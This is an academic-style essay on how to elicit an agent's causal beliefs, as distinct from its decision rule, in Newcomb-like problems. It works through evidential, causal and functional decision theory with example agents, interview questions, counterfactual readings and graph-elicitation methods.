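# Eliciting an agent's causal beliefs independently of its choices in Newcomb-like problems

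## How belief and decision rule combine in a Newcomb choice

A Newcomb-like problem is a decision problem in which an agent's act is evidence about a state that people ordinarily take the act not to cause, such as a prediction made yesterday or the choice of an exact copy of the agent. Philosophers have argued over such problems since 1969, mostly about the decision rule, the procedure that turns an agent's beliefs and utilities into a choice. The agent's causal beliefs, meaning what it thinks its act would bring about, are separate from its decision rule. An observer cannot learn these beliefs just by watching what the agent does, because agents with quite different causal beliefs make the same choice when their decision rules differ in a way that offsets the difference in belief. The observer therefore needs a form of elicitation, a procedure that gets an agent to reveal what it believes,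 that works without first guessing the agent's rule.

Humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that AI systems may well meet them, because other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's source code and weights.

### The problem and its payoffs

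The physicist William Newcomb devised the original case and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000; an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Beforehand a predictor has forecast the choice, and has put the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was one-boxing. The agent knows all this and knows that the predictor is usually right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the payoffs like this:

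| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the predictor predicted, yet most people who one-box leave with $1 million and most who two-box leave with $1,000.

After *Scientific American* described the puzzle in 1973, Nozick read the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve it. Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) published Nozick's count, in which 89 writers would take one box and 37 would take both. The count groups together people who made the same choice for very different reasons. Many of the one-boxers had calculated an expected payoff from the predictor's accuracy. Another, Robert Heppe of Fairfax, Virginia, held that the situation has the same structure as one in which the human moves first and in the open. Taken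 literally, that is a claim about what causes what, and someone who believes it doesn't need an unusual decision rule to leave the thousand dollars behind.

### Conditioning and intervening

Suppose 200 people have faced a Newcomb choice. Half took one box, half took both, and the predictor was right about 95 people in each group. Conditioning on an act means looking only at the cases in which it occurred. The opaque box was full for 95 of the 100 one-boxers, so P(full | one box) = 0.95, and for 5 of the 100 two-boxers, so P(full | two boxes) = 0.05. An agent who expects the same pattern to hold in its own case has these probabilities as its conditional beliefs.

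Suppose instead that the predictor fills the boxes as before, and then an outsider it did not foresee makes all 200 people take one box. The boxes do not change, so 95 + 5 = 100 of the 200 are full. The probability that the box is full when an outsider sets the act is therefore 0.5, whether the outsider makes everyone take one box or both. Decision theorists write the probability for one-boxing as P(full | do(one box)), using the do-operator from Judea Pearl's theory of causal models, and an agent's estimate of it is an interventional belief. The example depends on the predictor not foreseeing the outsider. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could in principle estimate such probabilities by assigning acts at random to similar agents, but only if the predictor could not have foreseen the assignment and acted on it.

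A causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects, makes the difference exact. On the ordinary view of Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition has one arrow to the choice and another to the prediction. The choice and the prediction each have an arrow to the payoff, and no arrow joins the two of them. An intervention on the choice replaces whatever normally produces it, which amounts to deleting the arrow from disposition to choice. With t standing for the possible dispositions, the two probabilities are:

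P(full | one box) = Σ P(full | t) × P(t | one box)

P(full | do(one box)) = Σ P(full | t) × P(t)

In the first sum, the observed choice changes the weights on the dispositions, because a person who one-boxes was probably disposed to do so. The weights don't change in the second sum, because a forced act is no evidence of the person's disposition.

The records of the 200 people do not show which graph is correct. MacDermott and colleagues also draw Newcomb's problem as a Bayesian network, a diagram that encodes only statistical dependence, with an arrow straight from the choice to the prediction. The diagram can be used to calculate conditional probabilities, but they stress that this arrow has no causal meaning. Someone who read it causally would agree with everyone else about every frequency in the records, but would expect people forced to one-box to find the box full 95 times in 100.

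### The two rules and their thresholds

An agent that follows the evidential rule, or evidential decision theory (EDT), chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. If utility is proportional to money, then:

EU(one box) = 1,000,000 × P(full | one box)

EU(two boxes) = 1,000 + 1,000,000 × P(full | two boxes)

The agent one-boxes when the expected payoff conditional on one-boxing exceeds the expected payoff conditional on two-boxing, that is, when P(full | one box) − P(full | two boxes) > 0.001. Suppose the predictor's reliability, the probability that the prediction matches the act given the act, is the same number p for both acts. The difference is then p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and the condition becomes p > 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) derives this figure, which many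 of the letter-writers of 1973 had already found. For 95 per cent reliability, the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* calculates expected payoffs of 950,000 for one-boxing and 51,000 for two-boxing.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, does not assume that the predictor is equally reliable for both choices. He shows that an evidential agent one-boxes if the average of the two conditional reliabilities exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. The predictor's overall accuracy cannot be used in place of that average, a point that Neal credits to the philosopher Isaac Levi. If 95 per cent of people one-box, a predictor who always forecasts one-boxing is right 95 per cent of the time. But the box is then full with probability 1 given either choice, so an evidential agent who understands the set-up takes both boxes.

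The causal rule, or causal decision theory (CDT), directs the agent to the act with the highest expected utility if an intervention set the act. The formulas keep their shape and the probabilities change:

EU(one box) = 1,000,000 × P(full | do(one box))

EU(two boxes) = 1,000 + 1,000,000 × P(full | do(two boxes))

A causal agent one-boxes only when P(full | do(one box)) exceeds P(full | do(two boxes)) by more than 0.001. On the ordinary causal picture, the two probabilities are equal, so two-boxing yields exactly $1,000 more in expectation, however reliable the predictor is. Writers often say without qualification that causal agents two-box. This is true if the agents accept that causal picture, which an observer may want to check.

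A very small doubt that the contents of the box are causally independent of the choice is enough to make a causal agent one-box. In David Lewis's version of the causal rule, the agent spreads its probability over "dependency hypotheses", which are full accounts of how the things it cares about depend causally on its act. Suppose an agent gives probability c to the hypothesis that one-boxing fills the box and two-boxing empties it, and the remaining 1 − c to the hypothesis that the contents do not depend on the choice and the box is full with probability b. Then P(full | do(one box)) = c + (1 − c)b and P(full | do(two boxes)) = (1 − c)b, a difference of c. With the standard payoffs of $1,000,000 in the box if it is full and $1,000 extra for two-boxing, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever c is above 0.001, so a causal agent who is 99.8 per cent sure that its choice has no influence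 will one-box.

This makes the belief hard to measure, since hardly any questionnaire can distinguish a probability of 0.002 from zero. Measurement is easier when the ratio between the prizes is smaller. With prizes of $1,000 and $10,000, the causal agent needs a difference above 0.1 to take only one box, and the evidential agent needs a reliability above 0.55.

### Four agents and two choices

The thresholds make it easy to construct agents who act alike for different reasons. Take four of them, facing the standard payoffs:

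| Agent | Decision rule | Belief about the predictor | Conditional probability of a full box (one / two) | Interventional probability of a full box (one / two) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Evidential | Reliable; the choice has no influence | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.5 / 0.5 | One box |
| Bob | Causal | Reliable; the choice influences the prediction | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.05 | One box |
| Cara | Causal | Reliable; the choice has no influence | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.5 / 0.5 | Two boxes |
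| Dan | Evidential | The predictor guesses | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | Two boxes |

Grouping the four people by their choices would not group them by their beliefs. Ann and Bob make the same choice but disagree about causation, and Cara and Dan make the same choice but disagree about whether the predictor is accurate. Ann and Cara agree about everything in the problem but choose differently.

People could come to hold Bob's beliefs in several ways. Some of the people whose letters Nozick read argued that if the conditions of the problem could be met, we might have to revise our view that backward causation is impossible. Others said they would one-box if the predictor made the forecast after they had begun to think about the problem, because their thinking could then influence the predictor by normal means, though some of them hoped to change their minds at the last minute. Neal argues that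 nearly perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. If a simulated mind is as conscious as the original, a participant cannot tell which of the two they are, and the simulated participant's choice causes the prediction. Neal concludes that the causal rule favours taking one box in that scenario.

Lewis observes that what matters in Newcomb's problem is that the prediction be causally independent of the choice. He says that making the prediction early is one good way to secure this, though it may not be infallible. Telling Bob that the prediction came first therefore gives him a reason to believe in independence, but the experimenter must still find out whether he believes in it.

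Dan's case is more ordinary. Lewis notes that when an agent rates the predictor's reliability below the threshold, both conceptions of rationality favour taking the thousand. So a two-boxer may have rejected evidential reasoning, or may have used it and rated the predictor below the threshold. Other decision rules add possible explanations for one-boxing. An agent that follows functional decision theory chooses as if it set the output of its decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Such an agent one-boxes even though it shares Ann's and Cara's view of the physical causes.

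Varying the visible sum reveals the size of the probability difference that an agent's rule acts on, but not whether that difference is conditional or interventional. The experimenter offers the problem repeatedly, keeping the large prize at $1 million and raising the visible sum, and notes where the agent switches to two-boxing. Ann and Bob both switch at $900,000, Ann because her conditional probabilities differ by 0.9 and Bob because his interventional probabilities do. Cara and Dan two-box at every positive sum.

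A theorem by James Joyce, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports a similar conclusion. Given suitable constraints on preferences among acts, it yields either evidential or causal decision theory, depending on how one interprets the probability in the formula. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a related and more general result about goals. They show that behaviour does not determine an agent's reward function and planning procedure separately, even for an observer who prefers simple explanations.

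### What there is to measure

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, offers a notation that keeps the two ingredients apart. Each agent has a variable D for the decision theory it follows and a variable M for its subjective model of the world. The act A depends on both:

If D = EDT and M = m, then A is the act a that maximises E(U | A = a; m).

If D = CDT and M = m, then A is the act a that maximises E(U(a); m).

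Here U(a) is the utility that would result if an external intervention set the act to a, and the m after the semicolon shows that the expectation is the agent's own and may be wrong. To infer m from A, the observer has to assume a value for D, and the four agents show what happens when that value is wrong. Someone who assumes that Ann follows the causal rule will wrongly credit her with a belief in influence. The task is therefore to measure M without assuming a value for D.

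D and M are separate variables, but one can still depend on the other. Sjölander draws an arrow from D to M because a causal agent may think harder about the effects of interventions than an evidential agent does. An evidential agent never uses its interventional beliefs to choose, so its answers about interventions will probably be less considered, and a shaky answer is only weak evidence that it has no causal beliefs. The notation also assumes that M has content apart from its role in choice, which philosophers who define causal belief by that role would reject.

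The simplest quantity to elicit within M is the unconditional probability that the box is full. On the standard payoffs it does not affect the choice under either rule, but it provides a baseline for the interventional probabilities. Suppose an agent thinks the predictor is 95 per cent reliable and is 90 per cent sure that it will itself take both boxes. Its probability for a full box should be 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14. If it also thinks that its choice has no influence on whether the box is full, both of its interventional probabilities should equal 0.14, whereas Bob's would be far apart whatever his baseline.

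The conditional beliefs must be the agent's own, and these can differ from the predictor's track record. Neal distinguishes the probabilities of an outside observer, who goes by past frequencies, from those of a participant, who knows more about the case at hand. He discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game show whose oracle is right 99 per cent of the time. The oracle asked one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer before deciding that her opaque box is empty. Although she accepts the 99 per cent figure, her probability of getting a million if she one-boxes is close to zero, so she would two-box under either rule.

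The causal rule uses the agent's two interventional beliefs, and the gap between them is the most direct measure of how much the agent thinks its act can affect the box's contents. These beliefs don't show why the agent thinks so. An agent with a large gap may believe in backward causation, or may suspect that somebody tampers with the box after the choice, and these two agents would react differently to learning that a witness has been watching the box all week. To tell them apart, the observer needs to know the arrows in the agent's causal graph as well as the probabilities.

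Questions about causal arrows need careful wording. Sjölander's own graph of Newcomb's problem has no arrow from the act to the prediction, but it has one from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, because a predictor might pick up signs of how a person reasons. An agent who accepts this graph could truthfully answer yes to "Can you influence the prediction?" while believing that the act itself does not affect the prediction.

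The same difficulty is sharper when the agents are copies. MacDermott and colleagues consider two agents with identical source code playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Intervening on one agent's policy could mean changing the physical result of compiling the code on that agent's machine alone, which leaves the twin's policy unchanged, or changing how the code compiles on every machine, which changes the twin's policy too. Two agents who agree about the machines could therefore give opposite answers about whether the twin's policy would change, because they interpret the question as referring to different interventions.

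## Direct questions about prediction, intervention and counterfactuals

An observer who wants to know what someone believes about the boxes can simply ask. The wording needs care, because an everyday phrase such as "if you take one box" can express a conditional belief, an interventional belief or a counterfactual. Suppose that the predictor is right 99 times in 100 about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and that the respondent thinks it equally likely that they will take one box or two. An interviewer could put these five questions:

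| Question | Wording | Belief to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "How likely is it that the opaque box contains the million?" | Probability of a full box |
| Conditional | "Suppose you learn that you are going to take only the opaque box. How likely is it that the box contains the million?" (Then the same for both boxes.) | Probability of a full box given each act |
| Interventional | "The predictor has closed the box. Someone now tosses a coin, and because of how it lands, a device that the predictor knew nothing about makes your hand take only the opaque box. How likely is it that the box contains the million?" (Then the same for both boxes.) | Probability of a full box if something outside set each act |
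| Counterfactual | "Suppose you have taken both boxes and have not yet looked inside the opaque one. How likely is it that it would have contained the million if you had taken only that box?" | What would have followed from the other act |
| Arrows | "Consider your way of deciding, your choice, the prediction, the contents of the box and your winnings. For each pair, does the first directly affect the second, the second directly affect the first, or neither?" | The respondent's causal graph |

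The conditional question is worded in terms of learning about the choice because people draw different conclusions from an act they observe than from an act that somebody sets. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, a survey by Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), describes an experiment in which Hagmayer and Sloman (2009) compared two causal structures built from the same three variables. In one, an action caused a second variable, which caused a third. In the other, the second variable caused both the action and the third variable, much as a disposition causes both the choice and the prediction in Newcomb's problem. When participants only observed the action, they drew the same inference about the second variable in both structures. When somebody chose the action deliberately, or something outside forced it, participants thought the second variable more likely to be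 present in the structure where the action caused it.

So people can distinguish an interventional question from a conditional one. But the participants treated a deliberate choice like a forced act, which suggests that many respondents would interpret "if you choose one box" as an interventional question. An interviewer who wanted their conditional beliefs would then record their interventional beliefs instead.

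The interventional question uses a coin because the predictor must not foresee the intervention. Suppose the question mentioned only a device, and the respondent assigned probability q to the predictor having known which way it would move. The two interventional answers would then differ by 0.98q, even if the respondent were certain that nothing done after the prediction affects the box. If q were 0.1, the gap would be 0.098, and an interviewer would mistake it for a belief that there is roughly a one in ten chance that the choice influences the contents. Tossing a coin after the box is closed makes foresight less plausible, but it won't help with a respondent who thinks the predictor can foresee coin tosses.

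### What the four agents would answer

The four agents from the previous section can take the test, with the predictor's reliability now at 0.99. Ann and Cara both accept the ordinary causal picture and differ only in their decision rules.

| Agent | Baseline | Conditional (one / two) | Interventional (one / two) | Counterfactual | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara (causal) | 0.5 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.01 | Two boxes |
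| Ann (evidential) | 0.5 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.01 | One box |
| Bob (causal, believes in influence) | 0.5 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 | One box |
| Dan (evidential, thinks the predictor guesses) | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 | Two boxes |

Cara's baseline is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, and her interventional answers equal it. Her counterfactual answer is much lower because she is told that she took both boxes. This is strong evidence that the predictor expected her to, and she thinks the contents would have been the same whatever she did. Bob thinks the contents would have depended on his choice, so he gives the figure for one-boxers.

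Everyone here gives the same answer to the baseline question. Dan answers the conditional question differently from the others, and Bob answers the interventional question differently. Dan and Bob each answer the counterfactual question differently from everyone else, if respondents understand it as the interviewer intends. Ann and Cara answer every question alike, as they should, because they hold the same beliefs.

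On Ann's and Cara's conditional probabilities, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000; on their interventional probabilities, the figures are $500,000 and $501,000. If either of them takes one box, she is not following the causal rule, and if she takes both, she is not following the evidential rule. Bob's and Dan's choices can't distinguish the rules in this way, since both calculations favour one-boxing on Bob's beliefs and two-boxing on Dan's. An interviewer can therefore work out from the answers, before seeing any choice, whether the choice will be informative. With the standard payoffs, it will be if one of the two gaps, conditional or interventional, is above 0.001 and the other is below it.

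A respondent who is completely certain of the choice is harder to question, because the usual definition of conditional probability divides by the probability of the act and so gives no value when that probability is zero.

Real answers will be less clear-cut. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a 2014 review by Rottman and Hastie, who found that people's causal judgements usually move in the right direction but not far enough. If a respondent accepts the predictor's record but answers 0.8 and 0.2 to the conditional questions, this matters little, because the gap is still far above the threshold. Small errors matter more in the interventional questions, because belief in independence implies a gap of exactly zero. In experiments by Rehder (2014), participants who knew that a common cause was present still used one of its effects to predict the other. Similarly, a respondent could answer 0.6 and 0.4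 to the interventional questions without any considered belief that moving a hand affects where the money is.

One explanation for such results is that people add causes the experimenter left out. Told that jogging produces both fitness and weight loss, they may also think of cycling, which would make the two correlated even among people who jog equally. Someone who reads about Newcomb's boxes may likewise imagine a trapdoor or a dishonest host, in which case the small gap would reflect a real belief. The interviewer has to ask another question to find out, and the arrow question is a natural choice. This approach also assumes that the respondent answers sincerely from a settled view, which is a bigger assumption for a language model than for a person.

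### Two readings of "if you had taken one box"

Ann and Cara would give Bob's answer on another reading of the counterfactual question. Lewis (1979) illustrates the two readings in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* with a story from P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. The second conclusion relies on a backtracking counterfactual, which lets the past differ to fit the supposed act.

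Lewis thinks counterfactuals are vague and that context settles which reading applies. On the standard reading, the quarrel still happened and Jim somehow overcame his pride. To get this reading in ordinary cases, Lewis holds history fixed until shortly before the supposed event, changes only what is needed for a smooth transition to the event, and then lets the laws of nature run. Yesterday's prediction is part of that fixed history, so an empty box would still have been empty if the agent had chosen differently.

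The moments just before the event are an exception, because the transition has to happen at some point. If the predictor scanned the respondent's brain just before the hand moved, the scan might fall within the transition, and the standard reading would no longer clearly hold the prediction fixed. An interviewer should therefore place the prediction well before the choice. Lewis also finds the recipe too rigid as a general theory, since it rules out time travel and precognition from the start. Bob can therefore understand the question in the standard way and still answer 0.99.

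The 2022 paper *Backtracking Counterfactuals* compares the two kinds of counterfactual in structural causal models. These models consist of background variables, whose causes lie outside the model, and causal laws that determine all the other variables. For Newcomb's problem, the background variables can be the respondent's disposition and whether the predictor errs, which happens with probability 0.01. The act follows the disposition, and the prediction matches the disposition unless the predictor errs. The respondent took both boxes, so the disposition was to two-box.

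A respondent who answers without backtracking keeps both background variables as they were and overrides the law for the act, so that she takes one box. The prediction still follows her two-boxing disposition, so the box is full only if the predictor erred, which has probability 0.01. A respondent who answers with backtracking keeps the laws and lets her disposition change. She would have taken one box only with a one-boxing disposition, which the predictor would have foreseen unless it erred, so the probability that the box is full is 0.99. Ann and Cara can each give either answer without changing any of their beliefs.

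An observer who took the second number as a report about causes would conclude that they believe in influence. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows how easily this happens, using a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the background conditions stay fixed, the bottle would still have shattered without Billy's throw. If the background instead changes so that the nearest situation in which Billy doesn't throw is one in which neither child does, the bottle would have survived, and Billy's throw counts as a cause of the shattering.

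Respondents may well backtrack without being asked to. Lewis observes that when someone offers a backtracking argument, cooperative listeners shift to a reading that gives the speaker a chance to be right. Describing Newcomb's problem comes close to offering such an argument, because the description includes a predictor who foresees what people do. An interviewer can make backtracking less likely by asking the counterfactual question before the conditional ones. Phrases such as "would have to have been" in a respondent's answer are a clue to backtracking, since Lewis notes that the two go naturally together.

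Respondents who backtrack are not necessarily confused. Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, disagrees with Lewis and offers an analysis that lets people assert conditionals about later and earlier times together. For example, someone can say that if Adlai Stevenson had been President in 1953, the Vietnam war would not have escalated in the 1960s and he would have won the election in 1952. The claim about 1952 backtracks, and it sounds normal.

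It is better to tell respondents to hold fixed whatever their choice does not influence, and to let them decide what that includes. Telling them to keep the contents of the box as they were would remove the ambiguity but give away the answer, since Bob would have to ignore the influence he believes his choice has on those contents. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, discusses this reading of "had you chosen differently" and the difficulty that determinism makes for it. If the laws of nature are deterministic, standard theories have to deny either that the laws would still have held under a different choice or that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Both seem true when one holds fixed whatever is causally independent of the choice, and Gallow argues that denying either makes trouble for causal decision theory. A convinced determinist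 might therefore answer 0.99 on principle, reasoning that a different choice requires a different past.

The interventional question is safer on this point. The coin and the device explain why the hand moved, so the respondent has no reason to revise the past to make sense of the act.

### Setting the act or setting the policy

"Intervening on the decision" can also mean either setting the act, as the device does, or changing whatever in the agent produces the act. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two with mechanised causal graphs, which give each ordinary variable a mechanism variable that determines how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. The mechanism variable for the choice is the agent's policy, which determines what the agent does in each situation it may face.

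In the mechanised graph of Newcomb's problem, the policy plays the role that the disposition had before. It has one arrow to the choice and another to the mechanism behind the prediction, which in turn has an arrow to the prediction. The choice and the prediction both affect the payoff. Setting the choice cuts the arrow from the policy to the choice, while setting the policy leaves both of its arrows in place and so affects the payoff through the choice and the prediction.

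The causal rule maximises E(U | do(choice)), where U is utility. MacDermott and colleagues reconstruct functional decision theory as the rule that maximises E(U | do(policy)). In the original statement of the theory, *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the agent chooses the output of a fixed mathematical function rather than a whole policy.

An interviewer can ask about the policy directly: "Suppose that, before the predictor studied you, someone had changed your way of deciding so that you would take only the opaque box. How likely is it that the box contains the million?" Adding this question, and a functional agent called Fay who accepts the ordinary physical story, gives a longer table:

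| Agent | Conditional (one / two) | Device sets the act (one / two) | Someone changes the policy beforehand (one / two) | Answers that guide the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara (causal) | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.99 / 0.01 | Device |
| Ann (evidential) | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.99 / 0.01 | Conditional |
| Fay (functional) | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.99 / 0.01 | Policy |
| Bob (causal, believes in influence) | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | Device |
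| Dan (evidential, thinks the predictor guesses) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | Conditional |

Fay answers every question the same way as Ann and Cara. Even Cara agrees that a person who became a committed one-boxer last week will probably find the million. She two-boxes because the prediction has already been made and she can't change it now.

Fay's answer to the counterfactual question depends on what she imagines being different. She answers 0.01, as Cara does, if she imagines only her hand doing something else, but 0.99 if she imagines that her procedure had returned a different output, both in the prediction and in her own head. Asking what would follow "if someone changed your decision" is ambiguous in a similar way. Fay may take this to be about her policy, answer 0.99 and 0.01, and be grouped with Bob, although she doesn't believe that the act affects the prediction. Asking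 separately about the device and the policy prevents this.

Bob can be misclassified as well. The table assumes he thinks that the movement of his hand matters. Suppose he thinks instead that the predictor somehow picks up his deliberation, so that his deciding influences the box but his hand does not. A device that moves his hand bypasses the deciding, so he will answer 0.5 and 0.5. Because he still one-boxes, he looks like Ann, and the interviewer concludes that he follows the evidential rule. The interviewer can prevent this mistake by adding a version in which the device acts on the brain after the prediction and makes the respondent decide on one box. If a gap appears for the decision but not for the hand, the respondent thinks the influence starts with the decision.

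Ann and Fay both one-box in the standard problem, so their choices there do not distinguish them. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a variant in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second one only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full. Ann can see the million, so her choice gives her no further news about it, and she takes both boxes. Fay chooses the policy that she would want the predictor to find and does not update on what she sees, so she takes only the second. However, this test does not distinguish Fay from an agent that follows an "updateless" version of the evidential rule, which also selects a policy without conditioning on what the agent observes. Both agents one-box in the standard and transparent problems and cooperate with an identical twin in a prisoner's dilemma.

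The policy question puts the change before the prediction so that an experimenter could, in principle, check an answer by assigning policies to agents at random, letting the predictor study them and counting the full boxes. Changing the agent's brain or code after the prediction would not affect the box. Fay, however, is reasoning about what would be true if her procedure gave a different output wherever anyone runs it, including in yesterday's prediction. MacDermott and colleagues call this kind of dependence logical causality, and they concede that nobody can yet say how an agent would learn such probabilities from observation or experiment, even in principle. No experiment could show that a respondent had answered a question about it wrongly, and it is debatable whether the answer reports a belief or only restates the decision rule. The physical and logical graphs give the same numbers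 in Newcomb's problem, but different numbers in cases such as that of the twins with identical source code.

### Numbers, words and drawings

Ambuehl and colleagues sort the methods for eliciting causal beliefs by whether respondents answer in numbers, words or pictures. Numerical answers require the fewest assumptions, since respondents do not have to think in graphs and researchers do not have to translate sentences into probabilities. However, the number of questions grows quickly with the number of variables, and a long list may draw respondents' attention to causal paths they would otherwise have ignored.

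Answers given in words come closest to how people ordinarily talk about causes, but researchers do not interpret them consistently. Andre and colleagues (2024), whose results Ambuehl and colleagues report, asked people "Which factors do you think caused the increase in the inflation rate?" and had them answer in full sentences. Two research assistants then turned each answer into a causal graph. When one assistant drew a link between two factors, the other drew it too 77 per cent of the time. Their graphs were identical for 51 per cent of the answers. When one assistant's graph contained at least one indirect effect, the other's graph was identical 21 per cent of the time.

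The last figure is the most relevant to Newcomb's problem. Ann thinks that a disposition causes both the choice and the prediction. Bob thinks that the choice affects the prediction, which affects the contents of the box, so his graph contains an indirect effect of the kind on which the assistants rarely agreed. A respondent who writes that "the prediction and my choice go together" could hold either view. Ambuehl and colleagues leave open whether better coding, perhaps by language-processing software, would solve the problem, or whether many such statements don't correspond to a single graph.

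Drawings are quick and look complete, but they assume that the respondent's beliefs fit a causal graph, and an ordinary drawing can't show uncertainty between graphs. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that the missing arrows carry most of the information, because an arrow only allows for influence, while a missing arrow rules it out. Ann expresses her belief in independence only by omitting the arrow from the choice to the prediction, so the interviewer can't tell whether she rejected that arrow or never considered it. In an experiment by Ambuehl and Huang, participants' numerical answers predicted their choices well, but their drawings predicted neither their choices nor their numerical answers.

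Asking about one pair of variables at a time forces the respondent to consider each possible arrow. Tatlidil and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with drawing, using everyday objects such as a flashlight and a desk lamp. One group answered questions about whether one part would still do its job if another were removed, and the researchers built a graph from the answers. The other group drew arrows on a screen. For the four lamps in the first experiment, the questions recovered 75 per cent of the correct links and the drawings 54 per cent. The questions also produced 18 per cent of the possible false links, compared with 12 per cent for the drawings, but they separated true links from false ones better overall.

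Ambuehl and colleagues caution that the comparison depends on extremely strong assumptions. The comparison also measures how well the graphs match the lamps, whereas a study of belief needs graphs that match what respondents think. The questions may have done better partly because they made people work out something they had not considered. In Newcomb's problem, a false arrow from the choice to the prediction would cause an Ann to be classified as a Bob, so a method that encourages extra arrows is risky even if it is more accurate on average.

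One way to limit the risk is to ask fewer, well-chosen questions. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) describes a procedure for consulting an expert about a causal graph. For one pair of variables at a time, the expert says whether the first directly affects the second, the second directly affects the first, or neither. The procedure treats each answer as possibly mistaken, updates a probability distribution over graphs, and next asks about the pair with the highest expected information gain. This is the current uncertainty about the answer, minus the average uncertainty about it that would remain if the graph were known. On synthetic graphs and biological data, the procedure converged on the correct graph faster than when questions were chosen at random.

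Bonilla and colleagues want to learn about the world from the expert, but an interviewer could use the same calculation to learn about the respondent. If the interviewer thinks the respondent is equally likely to hold Ann's graph or Bob's, and expects yes-or-no answers about any given arrow to be correct nine times in ten, then the interviewer gains about 0.53 bits by asking whether the choice affects the prediction. One bit would identify the respondent's graph with certainty. The interviewer gains nothing by asking whether the contents affect the winnings, because both graphs have that arrow. The method assumes that errors are independent across questions, but a respondent who misunderstands "affect" will make the same mistake every time.

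Arrows also don't show how strongly a respondent holds a belief. A respondent may sincerely report no arrow from the choice to the prediction and still have a slight doubt, which at the standard payoffs can be enough to make a causal agent take one box. An interviewer who relies on the arrows should therefore use prizes of $1,000 and $10,000, because such slight doubts don't change the choice at those amounts.

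## Consistency across prediction tasks

A single answer about the boxes is hard to interpret because the interviewer has to guess how the respondent understood the question. The interviewer can instead ask for several forecasts, about other players' boxes, about the respondent's own box before she chooses, about the same box after she has chosen but before she looks, and about the box after something forces her act. These answers constrain one another because only some combinations fit both the rules of probability and a given view of what causes what.

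### A worked example

Suppose an agent gives probability 0.7 to taking one box. She gives 0.95 to a full box if she takes one and 0.05 if she takes two. Before she chooses, her probability that the box is full must be:

P(full) = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.665 + 0.015 = 0.68

This sum involves no causal assumption. Ann, Bob and Cara would all have to accept it if they held these three numbers.

Her causal beliefs matter once the interviewer asks about a forced act. If she denies that her act influences the prediction, and accepts that the predictor could not have foreseen the device that moves her hand, then the movement neither affects what is in the box nor gives her evidence about it, so both of her interventional answers must also be 0.68. If she thinks, like Bob, that the choice causes the prediction, they should be 0.95 and 0.05.

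Forecasts about strangers work the same way. If 140 out of 200 players took one box and 60 took both, and the predictor was right about 95 per cent of each group, then 133 one-boxers and 3 two-boxers had a full box, for a total of 136, or 68 per cent. Someone who denies that choices influence the boxes' contents expects 136 full boxes whether a device moves everyone's hands to take one box or both.

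After she has chosen but before she looks, she should answer 0.95 if she took one box and 0.05 if she took both. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, describe the principle as the Bayesian benchmark that the belief someone reports in advance, conditional on receiving some information, should equal the belief she holds after receiving it. Here the two beliefs can differ without inconsistency, because she learns more than which act she chose. If she wavered for an hour before taking one box, for example, she may reasonably think she was harder to predict than most people.

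Experimenters can also carry out the forced act instead of describing it. In *Causal Reasoning in a Prediction Task with Hidden Causes*, Ortega, Lee and Stocker designed a betting game in which players make predictions both after observing a variable and after an intervention has set it.

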